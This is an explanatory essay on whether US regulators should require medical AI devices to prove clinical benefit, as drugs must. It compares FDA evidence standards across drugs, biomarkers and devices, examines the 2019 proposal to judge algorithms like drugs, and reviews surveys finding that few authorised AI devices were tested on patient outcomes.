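# Should regulators require proof of clinical benefit before approving medical AI?

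## What regulators ask of drugs, biomarker tests and software

Medical AI is software that learns from scans, patient records or other health data to detect a disease, forecast its course or help choose a treatment. US law treats much of this software as a medical device, whether it runs alone or inside a machine such as a scanner, and its maker cannot sell it until the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) authorises it. An AI device is any medical device whose software uses machine learning.

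Most AI devices reach the market on evidence that they are accurate or that they resemble an older product, while the maker of a new drug has to show that the drug works in patients. A 2019 proposal in the journal *Science* would hold clinical algorithms to the same standard as drugs and biomarker tests. The dispute is about clinical benefit, which means that using the product improves how patients live, feel or function, or helps them live longer.

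An accurate program can easily fail to help patients. It may find tumours that would never have harmed anyone, or warn of a decline that the nurses had already noticed. But a trial big enough to detect a fall in deaths can take years, and if the program does help, patients miss out on that benefit while they wait.

### The drug standard

The FDA's June draft guidance, *Demonstrating Substantial Evidence of Effectiveness for Human Drug and Biological Products* (2026), quotes the legal test for drugs. The maker needs "substantial evidence" of effectiveness, meaning "adequate and well-controlled investigations, including clinical investigations". From these, qualified experts must be able to conclude that the drug has "the effect it purports or is represented to have" when doctors use it as the label directs.

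"Well-controlled" is the most important part of this standard. Patients can get better on their own or respond to placebos, and hopeful doctors can see improvement where there is none. A trial has to separate the drug's effect from these other influences, so the FDA looks for a comparison group, random assignment, blinding where possible and a reliable measure of response. To approve the drug, the agency must also find that its benefits outweigh its risks.

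For a long time the FDA generally expected two pivotal trials, the main studies behind an application. In *One Pivotal Trial, the New Default Option for FDA Approval*, Prasad and Makary (2026) explain that a second trial makes a false positive much less likely. If a company tests an inert substance, chance alone will favour the substance in about 250 trials out of 10,000, or 2.5%. The probability that two independent trials will both favour it is 0.025 × 0.025, or about 6 in 10,000. Since 1997 the law has also allowed a single trial with confirmatory evidence, such as laboratory work on how the drug acts or data from a related disease. Prasad and Makary, writing as FDA officials, announced that this would now be the default. They cite estimates that one pivotal trial costs $30 million to $150 million.

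The FDA's practice had changed well before the announcement. In *Changes in evidence used for FDA Novel Drug Approvals*, Kaplan (2026) reviewed every novel drug the agency approved from 2016 through 2024 and found that, from 2017 on, the most common number of supporting studies was one. Healthcare Purchasing News' *Many Drugs Approved by FDA Based on Results of a Single Study*, which reported Kaplan's figures, said that 59.1% of the novel drugs approved in 2016 had three or more supporting trials. By 2024 that share was 5.6%, and 69.4% of approvals were based on a single study.

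What trials measure matters at least as much as how many there are. A clinical endpoint records how a patient feels, functions or survives. A surrogate endpoint is a measure, such as a blood count or tumour size, that researchers expect to predict a clinical endpoint. The FDA prefers clinical endpoints "when feasible", but it approves many drugs without them. Prasad and Makary give the example of imatinib, a leukaemia drug that the agency approved in 2001 based on blood counts. National cancer statistics later showed a sharp fall in deaths as doctors took it up.

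Relying on a surrogate worked out well for imatinib, and drug approvals often rest on surrogates. MDedge reports a 2020 study in which the share of new approvals based on clinical endpoints fell from 43.8% in 1995–1997 to 23.3% in 2015–2017. RAPS's *Researchers concerned by underutilization of accelerated approval in oncology* describes an analysis of 385 approvals of adult cancer drugs between 2006 and 2025, most of them regular approvals that extended a drug to new uses on surrogate evidence. A separate route, accelerated approval, lets a drug onto the market on surrogate evidence while its maker gathers more data. The FDA's *CDER Drug and Biologic Accelerated Approvals Based on a Surrogate Endpoint* (2025) lists 333 accelerated approvals.

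Holding AI to the drug standard is different from making it prove clinical benefit, though people who argue about the first often seem to have the second in mind. Under the drug standard as the FDA applies it, the maker of a polyp-finding program could reasonably propose polyps found as its endpoint. The maker would usually, but not always, have to run a controlled study in living patients, because single-arm trials, which have no comparison group, are becoming more common in cancer.

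### From an accurate test to a useful one

A drug acts on the body, whereas a diagnostic program produces information that can benefit patients only through what someone does with it. Specialists in biomarkers (measurable signs such as a gene variant or a protein level) have worked on this problem longer than AI developers have, and they divide the proof into three levels. *Genomic Biomarkers for Personalized Medicine* (Matsui, 2013) describes these levels, which also apply fairly well to software.

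Analytical validity means that the measurement is sound and repeatable. A program that reads chest scans, for example, would have to give the same answer for the same scan and similar answers when a hospital changes its scanner. Clinical validity means that the result matches or predicts the patient's condition, so the people the program flags tend to have cancer. Clinical utility means that patients whose doctors use the program fare better than patients whose doctors do not.

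Most of the numbers in AI research belong to the middle level. Sensitivity is the share of people with the disease whom the test flags. Specificity is the share of people without the disease whom the test clears. A patient who tests positive wants to know the chance of being ill, which neither figure gives. That chance, the positive predictive value, depends heavily on how common the disease is among the people tested. For example, a hypothetical program with 90% sensitivity and 90% specificity could test 10,000 people in each of two places.

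| | Screening programme (1% have the disease) | Specialist clinic (20% have the disease) |
|---|---|---|
| People with the disease | 100 | 2,000 |
| Flagged correctly | 90 | 1,800 |
| Missed | 10 | 200 |
| Flagged wrongly | 990 | 800 |
| Cleared correctly | 8,910 | 7,200 |
| Positive predictive value | 90 of 1,080 (8.3%) | 1,800 of 2,600 (69.2%) |
| Negative predictive value | 8,910 of 8,920 (99.9%) | 7,200 of 7,400 (97.3%) |

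The software is the same in both columns, but a flag in the clinic probably means disease, while in the screening programme eleven out of twelve people flagged are healthy, and many of them will have further tests to find that out. Whether the programme is worth running depends on what happens afterwards to the 90 people flagged correctly and the 990 flagged wrongly, which accuracy figures don't measure. If a good treatment exists, a maker can use linked evidence, which combines proof that the test is accurate with separate proof that treating the disease helps. This is often sensible, but it fails when the extra cases the software finds are milder than those in the treatment trials, because the treatment may then do much less for them.

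Matsui also distinguishes prognostic biomarkers, which forecast how a patient will fare, from predictive ones, which show who will gain from a particular treatment. The standard example of a predictive biomarker is an excess of the protein HER2 in breast cancer, which identifies patients likely to benefit from the drug trastuzumab. Suppose that a drug cuts deaths from 40 to 30 per hundred among patients with a high biomarker score, and from 20 to 10 among patients with a low score. The score forecasts death well, but it doesn't help decide who should take the drug, because the drug prevents ten deaths per hundred in both groups. If deaths instead fell from 30 to 15 among high scorers and stayed at 30 among low scorers, the score would be predictive, because only high scorers would benefit.

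Statisticians call the gap between the two groups' gains the treatment-by-biomarker interaction. It is zero in the first case and 15 points in the second. To estimate it reliably, researchers need a trial that assigns treatment at random and includes patients with both kinds of score. To test utility directly, they need a different design, which Matsui calls a biomarker strategy design. They randomise patients to care in which doctors either use the marker to choose treatment or do not, and then compare the two groups' outcomes. Researchers could run the same trial with an algorithm in place of the marker.

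### The three routes to market for a device

Congress wrote a separate, risk-based body of law for devices. The U.S. Code's *Classification of devices intended for human use* sorts them into three classes by how much control they need to give "reasonable assurance" of safety and effectiveness. Class I devices need only general rules, such as those on manufacturing and labelling. Class II devices also need special controls, such as performance standards or patient registries. Class III devices are those that these controls cannot make safe enough and that sustain life, are substantially important in preventing illness, or carry an unreasonable risk of injury.

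A new device falls into class III automatically unless its maker can find a way out. The usual way out is 510(k) clearance, which works by comparison with a predicate, a device already on the market. The review goes roughly like this:

1. The maker names a predicate, and the FDA checks that both devices have the same intended use. It judges the use from the label that the maker proposes.
2. If the technology is also the same, the new device is "substantially equivalent" and the comparison ends there.
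3. If the technology differs, the maker must show that the new device is as safe and effective as one already on the market, with clinical data "if deemed necessary". The device must also raise no different questions of safety and effectiveness.
4. A device that passes joins the predicate's class and takes on the same requirements, as the FDA's *The 510(k) Program* (2014) explains. A device that fails stays in class III.

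The De Novo route is for low- or moderate-risk devices that have no predicate. The maker asks the FDA for a new classification and, if proposing class II, drafts the special controls. By law, the agency has 120 days to decide. Once the FDA grants the request, the device can itself serve as a predicate, so the evidence the agency accepts for the first product of a type sets the standard for later ones.

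Premarket approval (PMA), the strictest route, is for class III devices. The manufacturer must provide evidence on the device itself, and the FDA's *Design Considerations for Pivotal Clinical Investigations for Medical Devices* (2013) describes one or more pivotal clinical studies as the usual main basis for the decision.

Nearly all AI devices come through 510(k), which the Congressional Research Service (2013) described as much cheaper and quicker than PMA and not usually requiring clinical data on safety and effectiveness. In an invented example, an older program marks lung nodules on scans with 85% sensitivity. A new program for the same use runs on a different kind of neural network and reaches 88% on a few hundred archived scans, with no more false marks. The FDA can clear the new program because it is at least as effective as the older one, its predicate. The FDA can do this without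 considering whether marking nodules helps anyone live longer, and it may not have considered that for the older program either, if that program was also cleared by comparison.

The FDA Law Blog defends comparative review as well suited to the wide range of moderate-risk devices, while acknowledging that critics call it a "regulatory loophole" and an affront to what Congress intended in 1976. The defence is convincing for a new thermometer, because the value of a correct temperature reading is already well known. It is weaker for a type of software that has never been shown to benefit patients, because equivalence to a predicate device is evidence of benefit only if the predicate's own benefit has been shown.

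### Why even the strictest route can stop short of patient outcomes

The regulation behind PMA does not specify which outcomes make a device effective. As restated in the FDA's *PMA Clinical Studies*, a device is effective when, "in a significant portion of the target population", its use "will provide clinically significant results". Those results could well be longer or better lives, but they could also be a radiologist's correct identification of a tumour. The second reading is natural for a diagnostic device, because the FDA lists a comparison of "the results of treatment or diagnosis with a control" among the marks of a well-controlled study.

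The FDA also accepts a wider range of evidence for devices than for drugs. Under the Code of Federal Regulations (2012), "valid scientific evidence" includes partially controlled studies, well-documented case histories and reports of significant human experience with a marketed device. The statute makes well-controlled investigations, including clinical ones "where appropriate", the normal basis for judging effectiveness, but lets the FDA rely on other valid evidence if it is sufficient.

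The laws on drugs and devices share a central phrase, which requires a product to have "the effect it purports or is represented to have". Much of the practical difference therefore comes from what makers claim. A company selling a heart-failure pill claims that it treats heart failure, whereas a company selling detection software claims that the software detects, and a study of detection is a fair test of that claim.

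Congress has also told the FDA not to ask for more than it needs. In a PMA, the agency must consider "the least burdensome appropriate means of evaluating device effectiveness". In a 510(k) review involving different technology, it must consider "the least burdensome means of demonstrating substantial equivalence". Both provisions define "necessary" information as the minimum that would support the decision. The agency must also consider whether controls after a device goes on sale could reduce the data it needs beforehand, and it must train every employee who reviews device applications in the least burdensome rules. An early FDA guidance even advised reviewers to consider surrogate endpoints and historical controls (comparison with past patients) for PMA. Some lawyers want the drug standard applied more lightly along the same lines, as *Least Burdensome* (Zalewski, Griffin and Woollett,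 2025) argues.

These clauses do not ban the FDA from asking for trials, though. They limit how the FDA may have a maker prove what is required, but each comes with a sentence saying that it does not alter the underlying standard.

### Could the FDA ask for more without Congress?

The FDA could probably require proof of clinical benefit for some devices. The case is clearest in premarket approval (PMA), where the agency may specify clinical data that it determines are necessary to establish effectiveness. The statute also leaves the detailed rules on effectiveness to regulation, so the FDA could try to define "clinically significant results" for diagnostic software, and a definition based on patient outcomes seems at least arguable.

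The FDA could also require evidence of benefit through De Novo review, when the first product of a new type arrives. The U.S. Code expressly includes guidelines for submitting clinical data in 510(k) applications among the special controls, so the FDA could make such evidence a condition for that product and for every later one that uses it as a predicate. The FDA would have to show that reasonable assurance of safety and effectiveness depends on this evidence, and a maker that claims only that its product detects a condition would surely dispute this.

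Proof of clinical benefit would be hardest to require of devices in the 510(k) stream, which are the great majority. The FDA reviews whether a new device is as safe and effective as one already on sale, called the predicate. If the predicate was never shown to benefit patients, requiring that proof of the new device goes beyond the minimum needed to establish equivalence. The FDA could instead move a whole type of device from class II to class III, but it would need new information about the device, a proposed order in the Federal Register, an expert panel meeting, a public comment period and an explanation of why general and special controls together are not enough. The type must also meet the risk or importance test for class III. This is feasible for one type of software with a bad record, but it would be a very slow way to deal with all medical AI, and many low-risk tools would not meet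 the legal conditions.

A general requirement that AI devices prove clinical benefit would therefore almost certainly need an act of Congress, either to change what substantial equivalence means for software or to take software out of that system. The act would also have to deal with labels, because the FDA judges intended use from the maker's proposed label. A company required to prove benefit could respond by claiming less, for example that its program "marks areas for review" rather than "finds cancer early". The FDA has only a narrow power to look past the label. If it finds that another use is reasonably likely and could cause harm, it can require a statement about that use in the labelling, but it must still clear the device if it is otherwise equivalent.

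## The 2019 proposal to judge algorithms like drugs and biomarkers

The proposal to hold medical algorithms to a higher standard came from people who build them. *Regulation of predictive analytics in medicine* (Parikh, Obermeyer and Navathe, 2019) discusses software that uses large amounts of patient data to diagnose patients or predict what will happen to them. Ravi Parikh was then training as a cancer specialist at the University of Pennsylvania, where Amol Navathe taught health policy and medicine. Ziad Obermeyer taught health policy at Berkeley. They complained that "the barrier for entry of new advanced algorithms has been low". They argued that developers should test an algorithm on patients from outside the data it learned from (external validation) and on new patients as they arrive (prospective testing). They doubted that this testing was rigorous enough, given the FDA's recent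 clearances.

The 2019 article proposed that regulators hold algorithms to "accepted standards of clinical benefit", as it said they already do for treatments and predictive biomarkers. Researchers already had checklists for developing and validating prediction models, such as TRIPOD, but research checklists don't cover when a regulator should let a product into a hospital. The article was meant to fill that gap.

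The WAVE Clinical Platform is an example of what worried them. *Rise of the Machines in Cancer and Other Areas of Health Care*, a University of Pennsylvania summary of the article (Glickman, 2019), describes WAVE as an early-warning system for hospital patients whose vital signs may become unstable. Its maker, Excel Medical, made stronger claims for it. Gizmodo reported that WAVE could alert staff up to six hours before a potentially fatal heart attack or respiratory failure.

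The FDA's file on WAVE, which Innolitics reproduces in *K171056 · Excel Medical Electronics, LLC* (2018), describes it much more modestly, as software to "route, store, and display data" from monitors and patient records. The agency cleared WAVE in January 2018 because it did the same job as a Covidien product already on sale. Innolitics sums up the clinical evidence as "No clinical data"; the maker had submitted bench tests of the software.

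WAVE's forecasts came from an older algorithm, the Visensia Safety Index, which had been on the market since a 2011 authorisation, according to Chief Healthcare Executive's *Predictive Patient Surveillance System Receives FDA Clearance*. The same report cited research at UPMC, a hospital group in Pittsburgh, in which six patients died unexpectedly in the control cohort and none in the trial cohort. If the cohorts were the same size and the system had no effect, there would be about a 1 in 64 chance of all six deaths falling in the control cohort, so the result is encouraging. But six deaths are very little evidence, and unless patients were assigned to the cohorts at random, the cohorts may have differed in other ways.

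WAVE therefore supports the 2019 proposal's complaint, though not quite in the way the headlines suggested. The label the FDA cleared in 2018 did not mention forecasting, so, judging by that label, the agency did not accept a forecast of death on weak evidence. The label has changed little since. In January, the FDA (2026) cleared a new version by the same 510(k) route. Innolitics (2026) records that the intended uses are still remote consultation and data review, with a warning not to rely on WAVE as the only source of alarms.

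### The five standards

The article proposed five standards. Axios' *Scientists call for rules on evaluating predictive AI in medicine* (2019) describes each one, and Glickman's summary gives some of the reasoning behind them.

1. The FDA should check that an algorithm improves a meaningful endpoint. Survival would qualify, but so would a clinically relevant measure such as the number of misdiagnoses. Glickman adds length of hospital stay.
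2. The benchmark should be appropriate. Matching a doctor is impressive, but a hospital that already has doctors needs to know whether a doctor using the algorithm does better than either one alone.
3. Makers should specify the input variables so that the algorithm gives reliable results in every institution. If one hospital records when a nurse took a temperature and another records when the nurse typed it in, the same program will receive different information. The authors also wanted training data from populations as broad as possible.
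4. Makers and regulators should consider what clinicians will do with the result. A forecast of a surgical complication is no help if nobody can act on it. Medical Xpress' *Health policy analysts call for more stringent rules for AI medical applications* (2019) gives a stronger version, in which the question is also whether the intervention succeeds.
5. Rigorous audits should follow authorisation. They could find that performance has drifted, or that the algorithm is biased against some group in a way that only became visible once many hospitals were using it. The model was Sentinel, the FDA's system for watching products already in use.

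The standards on inputs and audits are sensible for any program, even one that is only accurate. The case for requiring proof of benefit depends on the standards on endpoints, benchmarks and interventions, and a product can do well on one of these but not the others.

The 2019 proposal uses Viz.ai's stroke software to illustrate an appropriate benchmark. The software looks for a blocked large artery in brain scans and texts a specialist when it suspects one. BioCentury's *AI software to detect strokes gets FDA clearance* reports that the company submitted a retrospective study of 300 patients that compared the software with neuroradiologists. According to a statement quoted by Robohub, real-world evidence also helped show that the software could notify a specialist sooner. The benchmark was good because it was the speed of the doctors who would otherwise have notified the specialist.

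An earlier text message benefits the patient only if treatment also starts earlier. AuntMinnie's *AI reduces treatment times in stroke patients* describes a later study that tested this at four stroke centres in the Houston area, covering 243 patients whose clots doctors removed between January 2021 and February 2022. The software was in use for 103 of them, and the researchers found shorter treatment times. Other studies had already found that faster treatment leads to better outcomes for these patients, so the combined case for benefit is fairly strong, but the Houston study came years after the product went on sale. The FDA had also authorised the product through De Novo review, so later triage products could use it as their predicate without waiting for any such study.

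### When the trials should come

In an interview with Knowledge at Wharton, a radio show from the University of Pennsylvania's business school, Parikh and Navathe described themselves as proponents of medical AI. Navathe warned that applying "clinical trial-type standards very early in the process" would stifle innovation, and said developers should first have room to experiment. Once a product is mature, he said, "We want to use the same standards" as for other medical technology, and regulators and hospitals should then monitor how it performs in practice.

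Drugs go through a similar sequence, from the laboratory to small studies and then to pivotal trials. Stanford HAI's *When AI Reads Medical Images* describes a comparable plan for software by the radiologists David Larson and Curtis Langlotz, with four phases of development and evaluation. It is hard to decide when the early period should end. A sensible boundary is when clinicians start to see the output, because until then a developer can run the program silently on live records without affecting anyone's care. Neither Parikh nor Navathe defined the boundary that precisely.

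Parikh said that trials should test for benefit by adding the algorithm to clinicians' existing workflow and seeing whether things improve, rather than by comparing the algorithm with the clinician. Many published studies of diagnostic AI make that comparison and don't examine how clinicians respond to the software.

Parikh also described working on an algorithm that predicts death in cancer patients. Its forecasts were extremely accurate, but it was sometimes hard to tell which variables mattered most. Doctors can check a short points score against what they know about a disease, but if they cannot follow how a program reached its answer, their best check is the outcomes of the patients it affects.

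### The argument as premises

The case for treating algorithms like drugs can be put as follows:

- Premise 1: Algorithms change which treatments patients receive, and so affect their health much as drugs do.
- Premise 2: An accurate algorithm may still fail to improve patients' health.
- Premise 3: Researchers can test whether an algorithm improves health.
- Conclusion: Regulators should require that test before an algorithm enters clinical practice.

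Navathe illustrated the first premise with atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat. Doctors add up points for factors such as being over 75 or having had a stroke, and the total helps them decide which drugs to prescribe. A more complex algorithm would do the same with thousands of variables. In testimony to a congressional committee, *Lowering the Cost of Healthcare*, Obermeyer (2025) argued more broadly that AI can help doctors and patients direct the products of biomedical research to those who need them. If so, a bad algorithm could misdirect many good treatments. The premise is weaker for software that only sorts a work list or displays data, but a single rule for all AI devices would cover that software too.

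Few people dispute the second premise. Eric Topol, a cardiologist and researcher who was not involved in the article, told Axios that an algorithm "can actually have no benefit", and that one built on the wrong variables can do harm. At about the same time, the National Academies found "sparse evidence for improved processes or outcomes" where health systems had used AI tools. More recently, epocrates' *AI medical device clearance skips outcomes data* (2026) reports that makers have validated almost all authorised AI devices only on accuracy or other surrogates.

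The third premise is true in principle. Researchers can run the same kind of randomised trial as for a biomarker strategy, and can randomise whole wards or hospitals as well as single patients. Whether the trial can be kept to a reasonable size and cost depends heavily on how much good the algorithm does, as the example below shows.

Even if all three premises hold, the conclusion depends on two more claims. The first is that the FDA, rather than hospitals or insurers, should demand the proof, and should do so before sale. The second is that patients would lose less by waiting for good tools than they would from useless or harmful ones. Navathe mostly took these claims for granted. He said of the FDA that making sure a product improves outcomes before it enters practice is "largely what it's doing already for medications and devices". That is roughly right for drugs but mostly wrong for devices,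 because so many of them go through 510(k). Navathe also asked for the standard that applies to "any other medical technology", which would leave the requirements for most algorithms unchanged, so the proposal depends on the comparison with drugs in particular.

Another limit is that a stricter test for devices would not cover all medical algorithms. In 2016 Congress excluded certain health software from the legal definition of a device, so some algorithms that support clinical decisions can avoid FDA oversight altogether, according to Scientific American.

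### Alarms about what clinicians already suspect

The proposal's most interesting point is that hospital records are largely a log of what doctors decided to do. Navathe gave the example of sepsis, a life-threatening response to infection. An algorithm may learn that patients who get antibiotics and blood cultures often turn out to have sepsis, and then predict sepsis to the doctor who ordered them. The prediction is correct but doesn't change what the doctor does, and Navathe described the doctor's reaction as "Well, duh. That's why I ordered those tests."

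Beaulieu-Jones, Yuan and colleagues (2021), in *Machine learning for patient risk stratification*, tested how accurately models can predict this way, using billing data from 42.9 million admissions to 973 American hospitals. For each patient, the models received demographic and admission details and a list of what the hospital had charged for on the first day, such as a chest X-ray or a blood culture, but none of the results. The researchers compared the models' accuracy with that of published models that had used full medical records.

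The measure was the AUC, the chance that a model gives a higher risk to a randomly chosen patient who had the outcome than to one who did not. A score of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is a perfect ranking. For death in hospital, the billing model scored 0.89 and the full-record model scored 0.95. Their respective scores were 0.82 and 0.86 for a long stay, and 0.71 and 0.77 for readmission within 30 days.

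So a model can rank patients very well without seeing a single test result. The full records may still improve the ranking substantially, since a model with an AUC of 0.89 ranks 11% of pairs wrongly and one with an AUC of 0.95 ranks only 5% wrongly. The comparison is rough, because the full-record models came from only two hospitals and had a full 24 hours of data, while the billing models often had much less. But the study does show that a high AUC is no evidence that a model has noticed anything the staff had missed. Beaulieu-Jones and colleagues suggest that a model meant to guide decisions about individual patients should at least beat the billing benchmark.

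The 2019 proposal also cites a finding about white blood cell counts. Patients with abnormal counts were, on average, more likely to be alive three years later than patients whose counts were normal but taken at unusual times. A doctor who orders a blood test in the middle of the night is probably worried, and that worry predicts death better than the count does. A model that learns from test orders may therefore just repeat the doctor's suspicion, but it can also mislead. If a doctor tests for a dangerous condition and the result rules it out, the model may still rate the patient as high risk because the doctor ordered the test.

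Suppose a hospital runs a warning algorithm on 1,000 patients, 50 of whom have the disease. At 80% sensitivity and 90% specificity, it correctly flags 40 of the 50 and wrongly flags 95 of the 950 patients without the disease. If clinicians already knew about 30 of the 40, and earlier treatment saves 5% of the other 10, the algorithm averts half a death per 1,000 patients.

| True alarms clinicians already knew about | True alarms that were news | Deaths averted per 1,000 patients | Alarms per death averted |
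|---|---|---|---|
| 0 of 40 | 40 | 2 | about 68 |
| 30 of 40 | 10 | 0.5 | 270 |
| 40 of 40 | 0 | 0 | no deaths averted |

Sensitivity and specificity are identical in every row, so a hospital could not use an accuracy study to determine which row it was in, even if the study were very large and perfectly done. The table also leaves out harm. In the middle row, staff respond to 190 false alarms for each death averted. If one in 190 false alarms led to a fatal complication, perhaps from an unnecessary procedure, the algorithm would cause as many deaths as it averted.

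The example is also a problem for supporters of trials. Suppose that 10 patients in every 1,000 die without the algorithm and 9.5 die with it. To have an 80% chance of detecting that difference at the usual 5% significance level, a trial would need roughly 600,000 patients in each group. If all 40 true alarms gave staff new information, deaths would fall from 10 to 8 and the trial would need about 35,000 in each group. Few makers could afford either trial. A rule that accepted only a fall in deaths would therefore keep out some algorithms that save lives, because no feasible trial could prove that they do. This is a good reason for the proposal to have allowed other endpoints, such as misdiagnoses. A trial could also measure how often an alarm gives staff new information and how much sooner treatment starts, which would require far fewer patients.

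### How well the comparison with drugs holds up

Parikh told Axios that most drugs and diagnostic tests meet standards of clinical benefit, and that algorithms used to decide on care should have to do the same. His claim about diagnostic tests is doubtful, because the FDA has long accepted accuracy as the main evidence for them. Nobody expects the maker of a new potassium test to run a trial showing that measuring potassium saves lives. A software company could fairly object that the proposal would hold its product to a stricter standard than the blood test whose results it uses.

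The best reply is that accuracy is enough when doctors know what to do with a correct result and have good evidence that doing it helps. This is the idea behind linked evidence. Doctors know how to treat low potassium, but they have no established treatment for "a high risk of deterioration", which could come from an infection, a bleed or a failing heart. Long custom is also a weak defence. Parikh argued in the Wharton interview that genetic and biomarker screening for cancer had also been poorly understood, and that regulators had failed to take the same early steps with them decades ago.

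The article's comparison is narrower than Parikh's remark because it mentions predictive biomarkers, not tests in general. That makes it more accurate but harder to apply. WAVE and similar products are closer to prognostic markers than to predictive ones. To meet the biomarker standard, a warning score would have to come with a specified response, such as a visit from a rapid-response team, and its maker would have to show that the response helps patients with high scores more than patients with low ones. The standard on interventions is a step toward this but, at least as Axios reports it, requires only guidance. The objection therefore works against a blanket rule, but not against requiring proof of benefit where nobody has yet shown that acting on the result helps.

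Another objection is that an algorithm, unlike a drug, affects patients only through the people who respond to it. An alarm that works in a well-staffed teaching hospital may make no difference on a ward where one nurse covers twenty patients at night. If a trial finds no benefit, the fault may be in the algorithm, the staff's training or the staffing level, and the maker controls only the algorithm.

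This difference is real, but it is mostly an argument for trials. If the benefit depends on how people respond, a study that leaves people out cannot measure it, which is why Parikh wanted to test algorithms inside clinicians' ordinary work. A drug's benefit also depends partly on behavior. Patients forget doses and doctors prescribe to the wrong people, and drug trials normally count everyone assigned to the drug whether or not they took it. The objection is stronger against relying on a single trial. A drug's effect on the body usually carries over from one hospital to the next, but staff habits often differ, and the maker may update the software after the trial. Proof of benefit for an algorithm should therefore come from several quite different hospitals, with audits afterwards, which makes the standard more expensive than it first appears.

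The last objection is that many drugs are themselves approved on surrogate measures, so a rule that made software prove longer or better lives would hold it to a higher standard than most new drugs. The authors can reply that they never proposed such a rule, since their first standard accepts the number of misdiagnoses. They can add that a surrogate in a drug trial differs from accuracy on archived scans. Researchers measure a drug's surrogate, such as tumour size, in patients who have taken the drug, so it reflects what the treatment did. Testing sensitivity on old scans doesn't change anyone's care. The closest equivalent for software is a measure like time to treatment in the Houston stroke study, where the staff had the alerts and could act on them.

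This is a good reply, but it drops part of the original demand. Misdiagnoses can fall because a program finds more disease that would never have harmed anyone, and treating patients sooner helps only in conditions where delay does damage. These surrogates need separate evidence that improving them helps patients, just as a drug's surrogate does. On this reading, treating software like drugs would require a controlled comparison in real care, with an endpoint credibly linked to patients' health. That is far less than proof that software saves lives, but much more than most makers have to provide now. G2 Intelligence notes that many AI tools can obtain 510(k) clearance on non-clinical data. Even when the FDA wants clinical data, makers have no clear guidance on whether they can use old records or must study new patients.

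## How many authorised devices have shown a benefit to patients

The FDA publishes a list of the AI devices it has authorised, and several research teams have searched it for evidence that the devices help patients. In the largest of these surveys, only three of 1,357 devices had a trial whose main outcome was patients' health, such as deaths, serious illness or readmission to hospital. That figure includes any device with such a trial, whether or not patients did better. The researchers' method was bound to miss some trials, but the figure is probably close to correct for the public record.

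### What the FDA's list counts

The FDA's list of AI-enabled medical devices had 1,614 entries in September 2026, up from 1,451 the year before, according to The Medical Futurist's *The Current State Of Over 1600 FDA-Approved, AI-Based Medical Devices*. Roughly three quarters are for radiology. *Growth, Specialty Distribution, and Regulatory Pathways of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) reports that the FDA authorised most of the listed devices in 2023 or later.

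Nobody knows exactly how many medical AI devices have been authorised. The FDA has said that its list of them is "not meant to be an exhaustive or comprehensive resource". According to the vendor IntuitionLabs, the agency finds devices by searching public summaries for AI-related words, so it can miss a product whose maker never mentions machine learning. Researchers' totals also differ. *Three Decades of Food and Drug Administration Authorizations* (2026) cites an early review that found 64 AI devices through 2020, while another count found 222 cleared through 510(k) between 2015 and 2020 alone.

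Each entry is an authorisation, and one product can have several. If a company gets five versions of a program authorised but ran a trial on only the first, a survey may count one tested device and four untested ones. The share of products with some evidence is therefore probably higher than the surveys suggest, though a trial of the first version may provide little evidence about the fifth.

The entries also depend on one another, because a small number of De Novo classifications underlie a large share of the later clearances. Muehlematter, Bluethgen and Vokinger (2023), in *FDA-cleared artificial intelligence and machine learning-based medical devices*, traced the predicates of AI devices cleared from 2019 to 2021 and found that more than a third descended from devices without machine learning.

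### What the surveys found

In 2024 researchers at the University of North Carolina published a survey of 521 authorisations from 1995 to 2022. MedTech Dive reported that 226 of them, or 43%, had no clinical validation data. The researchers counted tests on old patient records as validation, which is a fairly lenient standard. AuntMinnie's *Commercial AI devices lack clinical validation, study finds* quotes the first author, Sammy Chouffani El Fassi, as saying that makers boast of FDA authorisation as a mark of credibility.

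Windecker, Baj and colleagues (2025), in *Generalizability of FDA-Approved AI-Enabled Medical Devices for Clinical Use*, read the FDA's web pages and summaries for 903 devices authorised up to August 2024. The summaries described a clinical performance study for 505 devices, reported no study for 218, and were unclear for 180. The unclear cases and those with no study together make up 44% of the devices, almost the same as the 2024 figure, so the earlier survey may have counted unclear cases as having no study. About half of the 505 summaries describing a study did not give its design. Of the remaining studies, 193 were retrospective, 41 were prospective without randomisation and 12 were randomised.

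Ravi Parikh, who co-wrote the 2019 proposal, later led a survey of 691 devices cleared up to July 2023, *Benefit-Risk Reporting for FDA-Cleared Artificial Intelligence−Enabled Medical Devices* (Lin, Jain and colleagues, 2025). Six members of the team read the FDA's decision summaries and recorded the information on study design, accuracy, safety and outcomes. Three summaries included patient outcomes, and only 166 included sensitivity, so most lacked basic accuracy figures.

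In the same paper, six devices had data from randomised trials. The paper's figure of 1.6% is their share of the 368 devices whose summaries gave a study design. Devices with a documented randomised trial make up only 0.9% of all 691. The true share could be a little higher, because some of the other 323 devices may have had randomised trials that weren't mentioned in their summaries. Windecker and colleagues' 12 randomised studies are likewise 2.4% of the devices with a clinical study and 1.3% of all 903.

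Biomedical Observer's *Cancer AI Got FDA-Cleared. Now Comes the Evidence Check* (2026) describes a 2026 study that identified 149 oncology devices among 1,008 authorised between January 2021 and September 2025. Makers had tested 113 of the 149 on data from real patients, but only 31 with clinicians using the output and only 7 prospectively.

The largest survey, which also has the best-known result, is *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes* (Abulibdeh, Cajas Ordóñez and colleagues, 2026). It started from the FDA's list and a catalogue kept by the American College of Radiology, both as of December 5, 2025. The researchers used software to collect trial numbers from the FDA's 510(k) summary pages. Each number leads to an entry on ClinicalTrials.gov, the US government's public register of studies. The researchers then searched for papers that carried the same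 numbers.

Thirty-four devices could be linked to a registered trial. Twelve of these had results on the register, and 12 had a peer-reviewed paper. In 28 of the 34 trials, the main outcome was accuracy or another surrogate. Three trials measured a process, such as how efficiently staff worked, and three measured outcomes that patients would notice, a category covering survival, major illness, hospital admissions, daily functioning and quality of life. Most trials were small, with 25 of the 34 enrolling 500 people or fewer. Abulibdeh and colleagues propose that makers supply evidence in stages, before and after clearance.

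The article does not name the three devices, although its supplement lists the trials by registration number. It also does not report whether patients in those trials did better. The team therefore found three devices that had been tested for their effect on patients' health, but fewer than three may have been shown to improve it.

| Survey | Devices | Evidence the researchers looked for | Prospective studies | Randomised trials | Patient outcomes |
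|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lin and colleagues | 691, to July 2023 | Studies in FDA summaries | 53 | 6 | 3 |
| Windecker and colleagues | 903, to August 2024 | Studies in FDA pages and summaries | 53 | 12 | Not counted |
| Oncology study, from Biomedical Observer | 149, January 2021 to September 2025 | Studies in FDA decision documents | 7 | Not given | Not given |
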